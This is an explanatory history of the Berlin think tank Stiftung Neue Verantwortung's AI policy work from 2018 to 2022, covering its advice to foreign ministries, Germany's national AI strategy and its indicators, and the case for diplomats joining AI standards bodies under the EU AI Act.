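# Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's early work on AI governance and AI standards, 2018–2022

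## The think tank and its first argument about AI and foreign policy, 2017–2019

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV, roughly "New Responsibility Foundation") is a Berlin think tank that studies technology policy and is now called interface. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (Scott, Heumann and Lorenz, 2018) described it as an independent organization that develops ideas for how German politics can shape technological change and is funded by foundations, public funds and businesses. The paper began SNV's work on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for diplomats, which continued until 2021 in a project of the same name.

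SNV ran the project with the German Federal Foreign Office and the private Mercator Foundation. The Foreign Office began as a partner in a September 2017 workshop, and the 2018 paper acknowledged funding only from Mercator. By September 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (Saslow and Lorenz, 2019) credited both with funding the project. The Foreign Office was therefore funding some of the advice that foreign ministries should give AI more attention, although the brief carried a disclaimer that its views were not necessarily those of the funders.

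The project's exact end date is unclear. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* page lists eight publications from the project. The earliest is a July 2018 proposal for a German AI strategy, and the latest is a brief on AI standards from 25 August 2021. Interface's *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, the current web page for that brief, lists Philippe Lorenz as a former team member but does not give the date he left.

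Lorenz led the project and came to it from labor policy. The first paper, published on 15 January 2018, still listed him as project manager of "Arbeitsmarkt 4.0" (Labor Market 4.0), SNV's work on how digital technology changes employment. *Philippe Lorenz*, a speaker biography from the Washington think tank ITIF, also lists his earlier research on digitization and the German energy transition. Ben Scott and Stefan Heumann, who wrote the 2018 paper with him, sat on SNV's management board. Scott had advised the US State Department on innovation from 2010 to 2012, when Hillary Clinton was trying to adapt American diplomacy to the internet. Heumann, a political scientist, had worked in public affairs at the US consulate in Hamburg. Kate Saslow, the project manager, co-wrote the two briefs of 2019.

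The project's later work depends on a distinction between two kinds of international body. In a political forum, such as the United Nations, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, states negotiate principles or rules. A standards developing organization (SDO) organizes the writing of technical standards. These are published documents, agreed by consensus and usually voluntary, that set requirements, methods or vocabulary for products and processes. Well-known SDOs include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' organization. In its description of the project, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung noted that forums and SDOs differ in members and goals but often have similar structures and concerns, and it advised foreign policymakers to understand both.

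### The founding paper of January 2018

The paper grew out of the 2017 workshop in Berlin. Scott and colleagues listed 21 participants, ten of them from SNV, the Foreign Office and Mercator. The others included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as well as an investor, a journalist from *The Economist* and a representative of the engineering company Bosch.

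Scott and colleagues expected AI to become one of the central technologies of the century and were struck that it was almost absent from the foreign policy agenda. They used "AI" broadly, to cover machine learning, language processing and, eventually, automated decisions that could replace human judgment.

They worried mainly because of how diplomats had handled the internet. When Clinton made internet freedom a State Department priority in January 2010, many foreign policy experts considered it a distraction from more serious matters. Very few foreign ministries employed technology experts. WikiLeaks, the Stuxnet computer worm and the Arab Spring followed, and embassy staff had predicted little of it. Governments in most major capitals later set up cyber units in their foreign ministries, but they did so through small reforms, with what Scott and colleagues called mixed results.

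They took four lessons from this history. A small office for "all things cyber" had not been enough, so a special envoy for AI would not be enough either. Knowledge of the technology had to reach the people working on economics, security and democracy, and ministries would have to drop some other work to make room. They would also need to act as a hub for companies, researchers, civil society groups and other government agencies. They should expect trouble in hiring, since the best candidates might not come up through the diplomatic service. Finally, they should build regular revision into their work, using a five-step cycle that resembles the way software companies develop products:

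1. Acquire knowledge about the technology.
2. Define the problems and rank them.
3. Develop competing proposals for policies or programs, and test them.
4. Run pilot projects.
5. Draw lessons from the pilots and begin again, because the technology will have changed.

For the third step, ministries would use instruments that they already had. Scott and colleagues went through seven of them.

| Tool | Proposed use for AI |
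|---|---|
| Policy making | Settle the government's position and define red lines, especially on security and ethics |
| Public diplomacy | Raise awareness of AI's effects abroad, starting with the countries where change is closest |
| Bilateral and multilateral engagement | Exchange views with like-minded allies, then move toward common policies |
| International and treaty organizations | Work in expert groups and the lower levels of treaty bodies toward norms and perhaps binding law |
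| Convening and partnerships | Bring together people from different regions and sectors |
| Grant-making | Help civil society groups around the world build up expertise in AI |
| Information gathering and analysis | Have embassies report on AI markets and government programs, and try machine learning on the reports |

Grant-making and information gathering matter most for the later work, because the 2021 brief on standards suggests versions of both for ministries that cannot send their own people into standards development organizations (SDOs).

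Scott and colleagues applied the tools to three areas. In economics, they accepted that diplomats would promote their own countries' AI companies but thought ministries should concentrate on two risks. The first was that a few companies and countries would gain even more economic power. They cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the largest American and Chinese technology companies had spent between $20 billion and $30 billion on AI in 2016, far more than government programs had. The second risk, closer to Lorenz's earlier field, was mass unemployment. Industrial work had been a route out of poverty in much of Asia and Latin America, and robots could close it, which might lead to unrest and migration. Their recommendations included a review of each country's own AI technology, so that governments would have criteria for restricting foreign purchases of companies and patents.

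Scott and colleagues thought autonomous weapons were the most urgent subject. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They expected these weapons to be much easier to make than nuclear missiles or fighter aircraft, since civilian products would contain much of the technology needed for an armed drone. A military lead might therefore not last, and terrorist groups could obtain the weapons too. They called for a new system of multilateral arms control, with export controls, enforcement measures and criteria for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). AI companies and researchers would help design safeguards into products.

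This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own account of the technology. If the most dangerous component is computer code written for legitimate civilian purposes, export controls can do little. Scott and colleagues recognized that arms control would become "immensely more difficult" and thought short-term agreements unlikely. Twenty months later, Saslow and Lorenz described the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as stagnant.

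The 2018 paper discussed surveillance and bias in automated decisions under the heading of democracy and ethics. Megvii, a Chinese startup, was training facial recognition software on scans from a Ministry of Public Security database that held the faces of 1.3 billion people. Scott and colleagues feared that other authoritarian states would follow China's lead. Democracies had their own credibility problem because Edward Snowden's disclosures had exposed global surveillance by Western intelligence agencies while Western governments were promoting internet freedom. One recommendation was to give grants to research organizations around the world that could audit AI products and measure their effects.

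Scott and colleagues deliberately kept all of this within the existing structure of a foreign ministry. They also described a more "aggressive" option that would change how ministries hire, train and promote people, and even what it means to be a diplomat. They believed this was "ultimately necessary". But AI was developing too quickly for ministries to wait for a reorganization, and ministries work under political, budgetary, bureaucratic and staffing constraints. They wrote that asking more of most ministries "would likely be futile in the short term".

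The argument is reasonable, but Scott and colleagues themselves called the foreign policy response to the internet "not especially inspiring", and their plan for AI was to repeat its gradual method at a faster pace. They gave little reason to think that ministries would move faster this time without a crisis to force them. The plan also leaves the staffing problem mostly unsolved. They doubted that diplomacy could cope without people who understood AI research, yet they put off the larger reform, including the changes to recruitment and promotion that might attract such people. The lack of such staff becomes a more serious problem once SNV starts asking diplomats to join standards working groups, where they would need to follow a technical discussion.

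The 2018 paper contains no such request. The word "standards" appears in its recommendations on three subjects: labor statistics, the handling of data, and trustworthy communication between states as a defense against disinformation. The passage on data comes closest to SNV's later position. Scott and colleagues suggested that open standards for data could counter the concentration of market power in AI, which treats a standard as a tool of economic policy, but they did not name an SDO or explain who would write the standards or what a foreign ministry would do. Their section on international organizations covers treaty bodies and expert groups, with UN meetings on AI weapons as the example. None of the workshop's participants is listed as affiliated with a standards body. SNV's argument for bringing diplomats into SDOs was therefore new, although some of the methods it proposed go back to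 2018.

### Two briefs from 2019

SNV next turned to domestic policy, beginning with *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues, 2018). Lorenz and Saslow continued the foreign policy work and gave a lecture on it in Frankfurt in February 2019, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Außenpolitik*, an event notice from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute.

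Their first brief that year, *Demystifying AI and AI Companies* (Lorenz and Saslow, 2019), dated 9 July, covered the first step of the planning cycle, acquiring knowledge. Lorenz and Saslow argued that policy debates suffered from a poor understanding of what AI is. Most of the international conversation was really about machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from data and uses them to draw conclusions about new data. They broke machine learning down into four inputs: data, software, hardware and human talent. They also proposed a three-stage model for judging what a company can do, in which the stages are early-stage ventures, larger companies that use AI, and AI platforms.

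The scheme was intended for foreign ministries. Embassies could track where the four inputs were and which companies had them, and the ministry could then brief the rest of the government. As in 2018, one reason to do so was that governments that wanted a stronger AI industry feared foreign takeovers of their companies. In its project description, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung used the same four inputs to ask how reliance on other countries' data, hardware, software and talent would affect Germany's and Europe's ability to build competitive products.

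The September brief by Saslow and Lorenz is more polemical. It criticizes the ethical guidelines for AI that companies, governments and international bodies were publishing at the time, of which researchers at ETH Zurich had found 84. Saslow and Lorenz thought the guidelines had helped to raise awareness, but objected that terms such as "transparency" and "accountability" had no agreed meaning and that companies faced no consequences for ignoring their own principles. Their main example was Google, which had published AI principles and set up an ethics board that lasted only a week.

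Saslow and Lorenz wanted to base the debate on human rights law instead. "There is no international ethics regime," they wrote, "but there is an international human rights regime." States that ratify human rights treaties take on legal duties, and many have written those duties into their constitutions. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states are also responsible for doing everything they can to prevent, punish and redress abuses by private companies. Saslow and Lorenz again used the internet as a precedent, this time a successful one. Lawyers who wanted to protect people online had argued that existing rights apply there as well as offline, rather than waiting for a new treaty. Saslow and Lorenz saw no reason the same approach could not work for AI.

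They illustrated their point with two cases. The American Civil Liberties Union had tested Amazon's facial recognition software and found that it wrongly matched faces with a database of arrest photos, and that these errors disproportionately affected people of color. In Germany, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees was using dialect recognition software to help determine where asylum seekers came from. By April 2018 it had used the software in just under 10,000 cases, despite criticism from linguists and computer scientists. An error by the software can contribute to the rejection of an asylum claim, and a company's statement of values gives the applicant no remedy.

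Saslow and Lorenz named the UN Human Rights Council as the first place for governments to raise such cases, since it can launch fact-finding missions and reviews countries in turn. They acknowledged the obstacles: the United States had left the Council in 2018, China was still a member despite calls to remove it, and both countries, the two most powerful in AI, faced criticism over human rights at home.

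A more basic difficulty is that human rights law is vague in some of the same places as the ethical guidelines. Saslow and Lorenz admitted that it "remains far from clear how AI may affect human rights" and asked for research on specific cases. A treaty can oblige a state to prevent discrimination, but it does not specify how an engineer should test dialect software or what error rate is acceptable. Technical standards usually provide requirements and test methods at that level of detail.

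The brief only touches on this possibility. Near the end, Saslow and Lorenz discussed a report by Article 19, a freedom of expression organization, and wrote that a debate centered on human rights could inform engineers and "be part of future standards of AI development". They did not say which standards they meant or who should write them.

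## Advice on Germany's AI strategy and on national strategies elsewhere, 2018–2020

In early 2018 the German government was preparing a national AI strategy covering research, industry, education and regulation. SNV released its own proposal in May, two months before the government published its key points. An English version, the *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, followed in July. Lorenz and Heumann wrote the proposal with Dietmar Harhoff, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition and a member of SNV's executive committee, and Nicola Jentzsch, who had written a book on credit reporting.

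### An ecosystem instead of chosen technologies

In *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (the German original), Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) complained that the German debate was mostly about regulation, ethics and research funding. They wanted Germany's AI strategy to cover the whole "AI ecosystem", SNV's term for the linked researchers, firms, investors, data, hardware and skills that produce and use AI in a country.

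Harhoff and colleagues had two main reasons for favouring an ecosystem. First, nobody could predict how AI research would develop over the next five to ten years. Even the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had been hard to foresee. A government that backs one method may therefore back the wrong one, while an ecosystem lets several methods compete. Second, researchers were leaving for foreign companies. Harhoff and colleagues did not believe that more research money alone would stop this, because the best people go where they also find strong companies, investors and colleagues.

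They divided the ecosystem into seven building blocks. The most concrete proposals in each were:

1. Research: raise spending, award it competitively and start a "100 returnees program" to bring prominent researchers from abroad to German universities.
2. Skills: add AI modules to engineering and science degrees, and train "AI architects" who can take a company's project beyond the pilot stage.
3. Data: set up pools in which companies share data, open only to those that contribute.
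4. Hardware: secure long-term access to the chips that AI developers need.
5. Business: fund laboratories where small and medium-sized companies can experiment cheaply, and increase public venture capital.
6. Society: pay for online platforms and simple demonstrations in schools and hacker spaces, so that citizens can try AI themselves.
7. International work: begin with a Franco-German initiative, since coordination across the EU would take longer.

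The data proposal is the most developed. Companies could free-ride on a shared pool by using their competitors' data while keeping their own private, so only companies that submit data would be allowed to query it. Credit bureaus had used this reciprocity rule for decades. Harhoff and colleagues suggested covering the costs through tiered prices, with real-time data costing more than less precise data and large companies perhaps paying more than small ones. They also warned that competitors could use a pool to coordinate prices. Companies would have to state in advance what they wanted to analyze, and those that broke the rules would face exclusion and public criticism.

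They did not discuss how reciprocity shuts out start-ups and small companies that have no data to offer, though these were among the businesses the *Outline* was meant to help.

The hardware proposal is much less detailed. In April 2018 the United States had stopped exports of American components to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications supplier. Harhoff and colleagues took this as a warning to Europe, which had no truly competitive chip producer of its own, but they did not explain what Germany should do about it. They also did not rank the seven areas, so a government short of money could not tell from their advice where to start.

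### The funding estimate

Harhoff and colleagues thought that Germany spent too little on AI research, but no internationally comparable figure existed. The government had told parliament that it had spent €500 million on AI research over 30 years. To estimate current funding, Harhoff and colleagues added together €77 million for machine learning research from 2017 to 2021 and €30 million for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) from 2018 to 2022. The total of €107 million, spread over about four years, is roughly €27 million a year, which pays for about 335 researchers at €80,000 each.

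This figure is rough. Each period touches five calendar years, and dividing by five instead of four would give about €21 million a year, or some 270 researchers. But the estimate covers only federal money for programs that were clearly about AI, and leaves out the German Research Foundation, private foundations and the federal states. The state of Baden-Württemberg alone was putting €100 million into its "Cyber Valley" initiative. Harhoff and colleagues acknowledged these gaps but still considered it "safe to say" that the German government spent less than Britain or France, though they gave no figure for either country. They asked for a drastic increase without naming a sum.

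### Measuring national strategies

The *Outline* asked for measurable benchmarks but did not supply them. Heumann took up the problem with Nicolas Zahn, a visiting fellow, in *Benchmarking National AI Strategies* (Heumann and Zahn, 2018), which appeared in German in September 2018 and in English that November. They distinguished input indicators, which cover what a government does or spends, from output indicators, which cover what it achieves, and looked for both in six strategies.

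| Strategy | Main figures | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | AI industry contributing about €1.3 trillion to the economy by 2030 | No figure for state spending |
| United States, October 2016 | None for carrying out the research plan | Benchmarks only for the performance of AI software |
| Britain, April 2018 | 2,000 state-funded doctoral students by 2025; more than €7.8 billion in extra venture capital over ten years | Success criteria left to a new Office for AI |
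| France, March 2018 | €1.5 billion over four years, from a speech by President Macron | No output indicators |
| Finland, December 2017 | €100 million more for innovation; 4% of GDP for innovation in the long term | Few other figures, but a commitment to develop indicators |
| European Union, April 2018 | Public and private investment rising from €4–5 billion to €20 billion | No output indicators |

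Only China and Britain had set numerical output targets. Heumann and Zahn offered two explanations. Most governments had defined AI very broadly or not at all, and without a clear definition a government cannot count AI researchers or start-ups. The strategies were also primarily communications tools, meant to get ministries and the public thinking about the technology, and precise indicators seemed too specialized for that purpose.

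Heumann and Zahn reviewed eleven published AI indices and trend reports, most of them from consultants, and found that few explained their methods properly. Asgard and Roland Berger had compared countries by their number of AI start-ups, so DeepMind, which Google had bought for about €580 million, counted as much as a Berlin company with fewer than ten employees. Oxford Insights had ranked governments by their readiness for AI and placed Estonia, a leader in digital government, 23rd, behind Mexico and Poland. The Economist Intelligence Unit had mostly checked whether a country had certain programs, regardless of their budgets or effects. Heumann and Zahn thought better of the AI Index, a university-based project that published its data and warned readers that most of it came from the United States.

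They proposed that Germany run its AI strategy as a continuing cycle. The government would first decide which research fields and applications count as AI. It would use that definition to set goals, choose and fund measures to reach them, and select indicators to track the results. Regular monitoring of new research and applications would show when the definition and the indicators needed revision. Politicians would decide on measures and budgets, but an independent research institute would develop the output indicators, collect the data and publish reports, even ones that embarrassed the government.

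The division of labor is sensible, since a ministry that chooses its own measures of success can choose flattering ones. But Heumann and Zahn did not set any targets themselves, and some of their output indicators, such as the "agility of research policy", would be difficult to measure. They also suggested that the government could record what the Foreign Office was doing to develop international standards for AI, a subject of SNV's later work.

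SNV continued the work with appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. In its announcement *KPIs for AI-Strategies* (9 March 2019), appliedAI said the government lacked the tools to see how AI in Germany was developing or whether its policies worked. The two organizations listed about three dozen indicators in seven fields: research, training, the economy, society, government, international links and infrastructure. At a workshop, experts rated most of them from 1 to 10 for relevance and ease of collection. The named participants were Harhoff and people from BMW, Siemens, Google and the insurer Munich Re, so the ratings mainly reflect the views of large companies.

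The results, in appliedAI's *Mit Indikatoren zum Erfolg!* (2019), showed that the most useful data were usually the hardest to get. The share of products and business uses that involve AI scored 9 for relevance but 2 for ease, while researchers' citation scores got 1 for relevance and 9 for ease. Only the number of AI graduates per year rated high on both, with 7 for each, and counting them would first require a definition of an AI graduate. Public research funding, which the *Outline* had discussed at length, scored 2 for relevance because a budget does not show how well the money is spent. German participation in setting technical standards for AI also scored 2, although SNV would soon tell diplomats that this subject deserved much more of their attention.

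### The federal strategy and its update

The German cabinet adopted the federal government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 November 2018. Its section on research closely resembles the *Outline*, in which Harhoff and colleagues had written that a strategy "should not focus on individual research approaches and applications". The government wrote that its research strategy would "not be focused on individual approaches or applications" but on building a dynamic ecosystem. Both documents gave the same reason, that nobody could predict where the research would go.

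No available document credits SNV with the strategy's ecosystem approach. The government attributed the strategy to suggestions from a nationwide online consultation, and in its *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) it also cited earlier recommendations from a specialist forum and a hearing of experts with the chancellor on 29 May. Most respondents to the consultation supported the ecosystem approach, so it had wide backing by then. SNV had a clearer way to influence the December 2020 update, because Heumann was a member of the Bundestag's study commission on AI. He prepared slides for the commission comparing American and European strategies, *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*. In the update, the German Federal Government (2020) said it had included relevant input from the commission. This shows that Heumann had access to the process, but not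 which ideas were his.

The government's funding plans went far beyond the amounts in SNV's estimate. It allocated €500 million for 2019 and the following years and planned to provide about €3 billion by 2025. Averaged over 2018 to 2025, that is €375 million a year, the same as Macron's pledge for France. But comparing this with SNV's €27 million makes the government look more generous than it was, because the new total also covered support for businesses and the labor market, and part of it came from increases in research spending that were already planned. In June 2020 the governing coalition raised the total to €5 billion as part of its economic response to the pandemic.

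The government also promised at least 100 additional AI professorships. SNV had proposed recruiting 100 returnees from abroad, whereas the government wanted to create posts, whoever filled them. The closest equivalent to SNV's proposal was a program of Alexander von Humboldt professorships for leading researchers from abroad. In a dashboard of November 2020, the government planned to assign 30 of the 100 posts to that program, 30 to its AI research centers, at least 30 to a tenure-track program and at least ten to other initiatives. The update a month later "reaffirms" the goal of funding 100 professorships, but its discussion of them does not state how many had been filled.

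The two sets of proposals on data overlap considerably. Like SNV, the government wanted more use of industrial machine data, research on anonymization and synthetic data, and partnerships in which companies could share data without breaking competition law. But it relied on voluntary sharing, and its chapter on data includes neither a reciprocity rule nor tiered prices. It paid more attention than SNV to companies with little data of their own, and hoped to help them by opening up public data. Many of its commitments were only to "assess" or "consider" a measure. One of these led to GAIA-X, a shared European data infrastructure whose concept two ministries presented in October 2019. By the end of 2020 the government was still working on a separate data strategy.

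SNV's requests on monitoring were its most extensive, but at first they were the least fulfilled. Heumann and Zahn noted in their English edition that critics had faulted the new strategy for lacking clear and measurable objectives. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, had also called for "quantifiable goals and concrete measures" in the introduction to its studies of national strategies, which accompanies its *Evaluation of the German AI Strategy*.

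The criticism was a little too broad. Besides the professorships, the government had promised a network of at least twelve research centers and application hubs, advice from "AI trainers" for at least 1,000 companies a year, and 50 flagship environmental projects. Heumann and Zahn had counted Britain's 2,000 doctoral students as an output target, so by their own method the professorships should count as well. The government's reporting was the bigger weakness. In its one-year interim report, *Zwischenbericht ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019), it wrote that 33 AI trainers had started work, but not how many companies they had reached. It did report that there were 192 AI professorships, based on a February 2019 study, and 214 AI start-ups, based on a figure from appliedAI. The experts at the SNV workshop had rated the number of start-ups only 4 out of 10 for relevance.

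By December 2020 the government had moved closer to SNV's position. It was compiling indicators on AI in business, higher education, research publications and public opinion. It had also commissioned a three-year study of digitalization in companies from a group of research institutes led by ZEW, an economics institute in Mannheim. Its new AI Observatory, which covers work and society, planned to publish its first indicators in 2021. SNV had wanted one independent institute to track the whole ecosystem, but the update's description of monitoring doesn't mention one.

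### Later assessments

Members of the Bundestag questioned how the government could coordinate a reduced budget split among twelve ministries. The government answered that it would take stock of measures and goals before revising the strategy, using its own interim report as the basis. In 2020 it consulted seven expert forums, which wanted AI used much more widely. According to the update, only about 6% of the companies surveyed used AI. In 2019, 30% of German businesses that used AI had vacancies for AI specialists, and 43% of those positions stayed empty.

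These figures describe serious problems but cannot show whether the strategy had helped. The government called its survey of AI in companies the first overview of the subject, so it had no figure from before the strategy for comparison. This supports Heumann and Zahn's case for setting up the measurements at the start.

The research ministry later published its own AI action plan. ResearchConnect reported in *BMBF Launches New Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* that the ministry's AI research budget was €1.6 billion for the parliamentary term and that the plan included preparations to develop the overall strategy further.

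### Memos on Africa and the United States

In 2020 SNV extended its work on national AI strategies to foreign policy in two memos. SNV's project page dates *Foreign Policy Engagement with African Artificial Intelligence* to 27 July and *Understanding US Federal AI Policy* to 3 December. The first started from the many national AI strategies already published and turned to Africa, which had been absent from Heumann and Zahn's comparison. The second, subtitled "recommitting to a transatlantic coalition on AI", appeared a month after the US presidential election. Two years earlier, Heumann and Zahn had written that the US government seemed to be leaving AI largely to Silicon Valley and the Defense Department.

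## The case for bringing diplomats into AI standards bodies, 2020–2021

In September 2020, between its memos on Africa and the United States, SNV published Lorenz's *AI Governance through Political Fora and Standards Developing Organizations*, which turned its foreign policy work toward technical standards. Lorenz wrote it for foreign ministries that wanted a say in AI ethics but had little time or money to spend on it. He thought these ministries could not choose well which international bodies to take part in without knowing who belongs to each, what the members want and how the bodies influence one another, so he mapped the bodies.

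He divided international governance into two dimensions, political forums and SDOs. Both were working on AI ethics, but they had little else in common.

| | Political forums | SDOs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | UN, OECD, European Commission | ISO, IEC, IEEE Standards Association |
| Main participants | States | Companies |
| Goals | Ethical principles and, in some cases, binding regulation | Products that work together and can enter markets; more recently, AI ethics |
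| Outputs | Often non-binding principles | Industry standards agreed by consensus |
| Access for diplomats | Their usual place of work | Limited by membership rules or by the technical knowledge required |

Lorenz held that diplomacy alone was not enough because discussions of ethics are useless unless they lead to concrete policies, and political forums often stopped at principles. Dozens of governments support the OECD's 2019 AI principles, for example, but none is legally bound by them. Meanwhile, companies were writing standards on the same subjects, and he expected those standards to affect what states could later negotiate.

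He also wrote that policymakers generally couldn't take part in SDOs, either because the SDOs barred them or because the work required too much technical and industry knowledge. Formal bars were less of an obstacle than he suggested. A year earlier, *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) had explained that anyone could join the IEEE's working groups on AI ethics by contacting them. The American committee that feeds into ISO's work on AI was open to any US national with a material interest in it.

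Cihon, a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, was writing for AI laboratories and researchers. He worried that competition to build advanced AI would lead developers to neglect safety, and he explained more fully than Lorenz how a voluntary standard can come to bind companies. Firms follow some standards out of self-interest. For example, a laptop that ignores the Wi-Fi standard cannot connect to Wi-Fi networks. Other standards, such as those on pollution, benefit other people at the firm's expense, so somebody outside the firm has to enforce them or reward compliance.

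Governments can spread standards through laws and purchasing rules, and large companies can do so through contracts with their suppliers. World Trade Organization rules also require countries to use international standards for products where effective and appropriate ones exist. Cihon's example of success was ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries. He expected standards for basic AI research to spread much less easily because that research is far removed from any sale.

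The ethical standards that interested Lorenz look more like the pollution case. A company that tests its software for bias bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Cihon was more hopeful and classed the IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias among the standards that firms would adopt for their own advantage. If he was wrong, such a standard would need legal backing.

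### The argument of the 2021 brief

Lorenz made his full case in August 2021, in a policy brief that Interface still publishes as *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*. He drew on Saslow's interviews with experts and on an online workshop held that February, but did not attribute particular claims to either. He wrote that European diplomats were helping to negotiate AI rules at the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI but staying away from the SDOs.

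On human rights, he argued that standards turn ethical principles into design requirements. For example, the IEEE's P7001 project set out to define levels of transparency that an engineer could measure. Other IEEE projects dealt with algorithmic bias and with systems that fail safely. ISO and IEC had a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, with a working group on trustworthiness. Human rights law lacks this kind of detail, and Saslow and Lorenz had not supplied it in 2019.

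But many of these projects could not have imposed any requirements. Of the six SC 42 documents that Lorenz listed, three were technical reports (TRs), which only give information. Design requirements also leave open how people use a product. Lorenz himself pointed out that similar neural networks can look for cancerous tissue or compare a face with a database of mugshots. A standard might make the face matching more accurate, but a government still has to decide whether its police may use it.

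The economic argument is more familiar. Standards open markets by letting products from different companies work together, but a country can also misuse them as trade barriers, so economics ministries had always handled the subject. Lorenz thought leaving the subject to them alone no longer made sense. His main evidence was China, which was exporting its own standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of infrastructure projects abroad, and whose nationals held a growing number of chairs and secretariats in SDOs. He added that Chinese companies were using SDOs much as American and European ones did, and that American companies had led standardization in information technology for years.

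### Legal force through the AI Act

The strongest part of the case came from the European Commission, which had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 40 applied a long-standing method of EU product law to them:

1. The law states what a product must achieve, in general terms.
2. The Commission asks a European SDO (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) for a harmonized standard that fills in the technical details.
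3. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Lawyers call the last step the presumption of conformity. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to show another way that it complies with the law, which usually means more work and less certainty. In its regulation on standardization, the European Union (2012) wanted these legal requirements "precisely defined" so that the SDOs would not misinterpret them.

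That is harder with AI than with many other products. The Commission expected to need standards on training data, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, human oversight and testing. If the law only demands effective human oversight, whoever writes the standard has to decide how much is enough, which supports Lorenz's claim that technical committees make political choices.

Lorenz slightly overstated the effect when he wrote that companies which implement the standards "abide by" the draft's provisions for high-risk systems. Implementing a standard creates only a presumption, which an authority can challenge and which extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. His own endnote quotes the clause containing the second limit. CEN and CENELEC had only just created a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, and Lorenz thought the standards could be years away. He considered the delay useful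 because it would give diplomats time to learn how the process worked.

### The comparison of national strategies

Lorenz's last reason for involving diplomats was that states were adopting their own standards strategies. An annex to the brief compares four of them.

| | Documents | International promotion | Focus | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal standards plan (2019) and the final report of the National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Strong | Defense and leadership | Open more federal data for AI training |
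| China | Standardization white paper (2018) and the Communist Party's proposal for the 14th five-year plan | Strong | Economy and leadership | Use public data for AI training and state surveillance |
| EU | CEN and CENELEC road map (2020) | Medium | Regulation and human-centric AI | Protect privacy and inform people about automated decisions |
| Germany | Road map by DIN, the national standards body, and its electrotechnical partner DKE (2020) | Weak | Regulation and human-centric AI | Treat data protection as a mark of quality |

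Lorenz concluded that the United States and China were using AI standards to pursue their wider political goals, while Europe's strategy had no foreign policy dimension. Such a difference is plausible, but his comparison exaggerates it. He assessed the United States and China using a standards plan and a broad statement of national strategy, but for the EU and Germany he used only road maps from standards bodies, which were unlikely to discuss geopolitics at length. He also gave no criteria for rating promotion as strong, medium or weak.

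The claim that many other countries had such strategies is even weaker. Lorenz counted Britain among them, but one of the documents he cited was a review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, where "standards" means rules of conduct for people in public office.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

Diplomats who want to influence a standard need to know where the decisions are made, and Lorenz devoted part of the brief to this. National standardization committees, such as DIN in Germany, are the members of ISO and IEC. Each runs "mirror committees" that follow the international work and prepare the national position. Together with the voting rules that ISO (2020) set out in its guide *My ISO job*, the process looks roughly like this:

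1. National committees tell the SDO that they need a standard.
2. A working group writes a draft. The national committees choose the experts who sit in it.
3. The responsible committee circulates further drafts until its members agree on the technical content.
4. All ISO members have 12 weeks to comment and vote.
5. ISO publishes the approved standard, in some cases after a final two-month vote.

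To pass the 12-week vote, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members, which are the countries that have signed up to work on the subject. No more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative, including votes from countries that did not help develop the standard. If 30 participating members and ten other countries vote, the draft needs 20 votes from the participating members, and 11 negative votes from any of the 40 countries would stop it.

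No country can therefore block a standard alone. A government that dislikes a draft needs allies, which diplomats are good at finding. But the national committees hold the votes. DIN's members include companies, universities and industry associations, so the German Foreign Office would have to persuade them before seeking support abroad. Lorenz also noted that much of the preparatory work takes place among experts, where a person's reputation matters more than the country or organization they represent.

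After the vote on an international standard, ISO and IEC members may adopt it, change it or leave it alone. Lorenz was therefore wrong to write that international standards "supersede any competing national standards" and that all member states adopt them. World Trade Organization rules put some pressure on governments to use international standards, but Cihon reported that Chinese national standards for cloud computing, industrial software and big data differed from the international ones, and that nobody had challenged them under those rules.

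The description fits Europe much better. CEN's *Date of withdrawal*, a page of guidance for standards writers, gives members a period, normally six months, to publish a new European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Some members outside the European Economic Area that did not vote for the standard are exempt. From the time European work on a subject starts, CEN's *Standstill* also bars members from publishing a national standard that could interfere with it. Lorenz also wrote that every country has one vote at CEN and CENELEC, but CEN adopts European standards by weighted vote.

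These corrections affect his advice to diplomats, which was to start with their national committee and rely on its expertise when choosing among the European and international bodies. For a European ministry with few staff, JTC 21 would have been the obvious choice, because European standards displace national ones and can carry legal weight under EU law. International work would still matter, since CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC to cooperate and avoid duplicating standards.

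### What foreign ministries should do

Lorenz suggested that ministries could engage actively, by joining the working groups, or passively, by monitoring them and paying others to take part. For passive engagement, he reused two of the tools from the 2018 paper, embassy reporting and grants.

Lorenz suggested that monitoring start with the national committees, which know what other countries and large companies are trying to achieve. Embassies could add reports. Ministries could also ask companies about tensions in the working groups, or hire outside analysts when a subject became too technical. He wrote that governments had so far seen this information mostly from the viewpoint of industrial policy.

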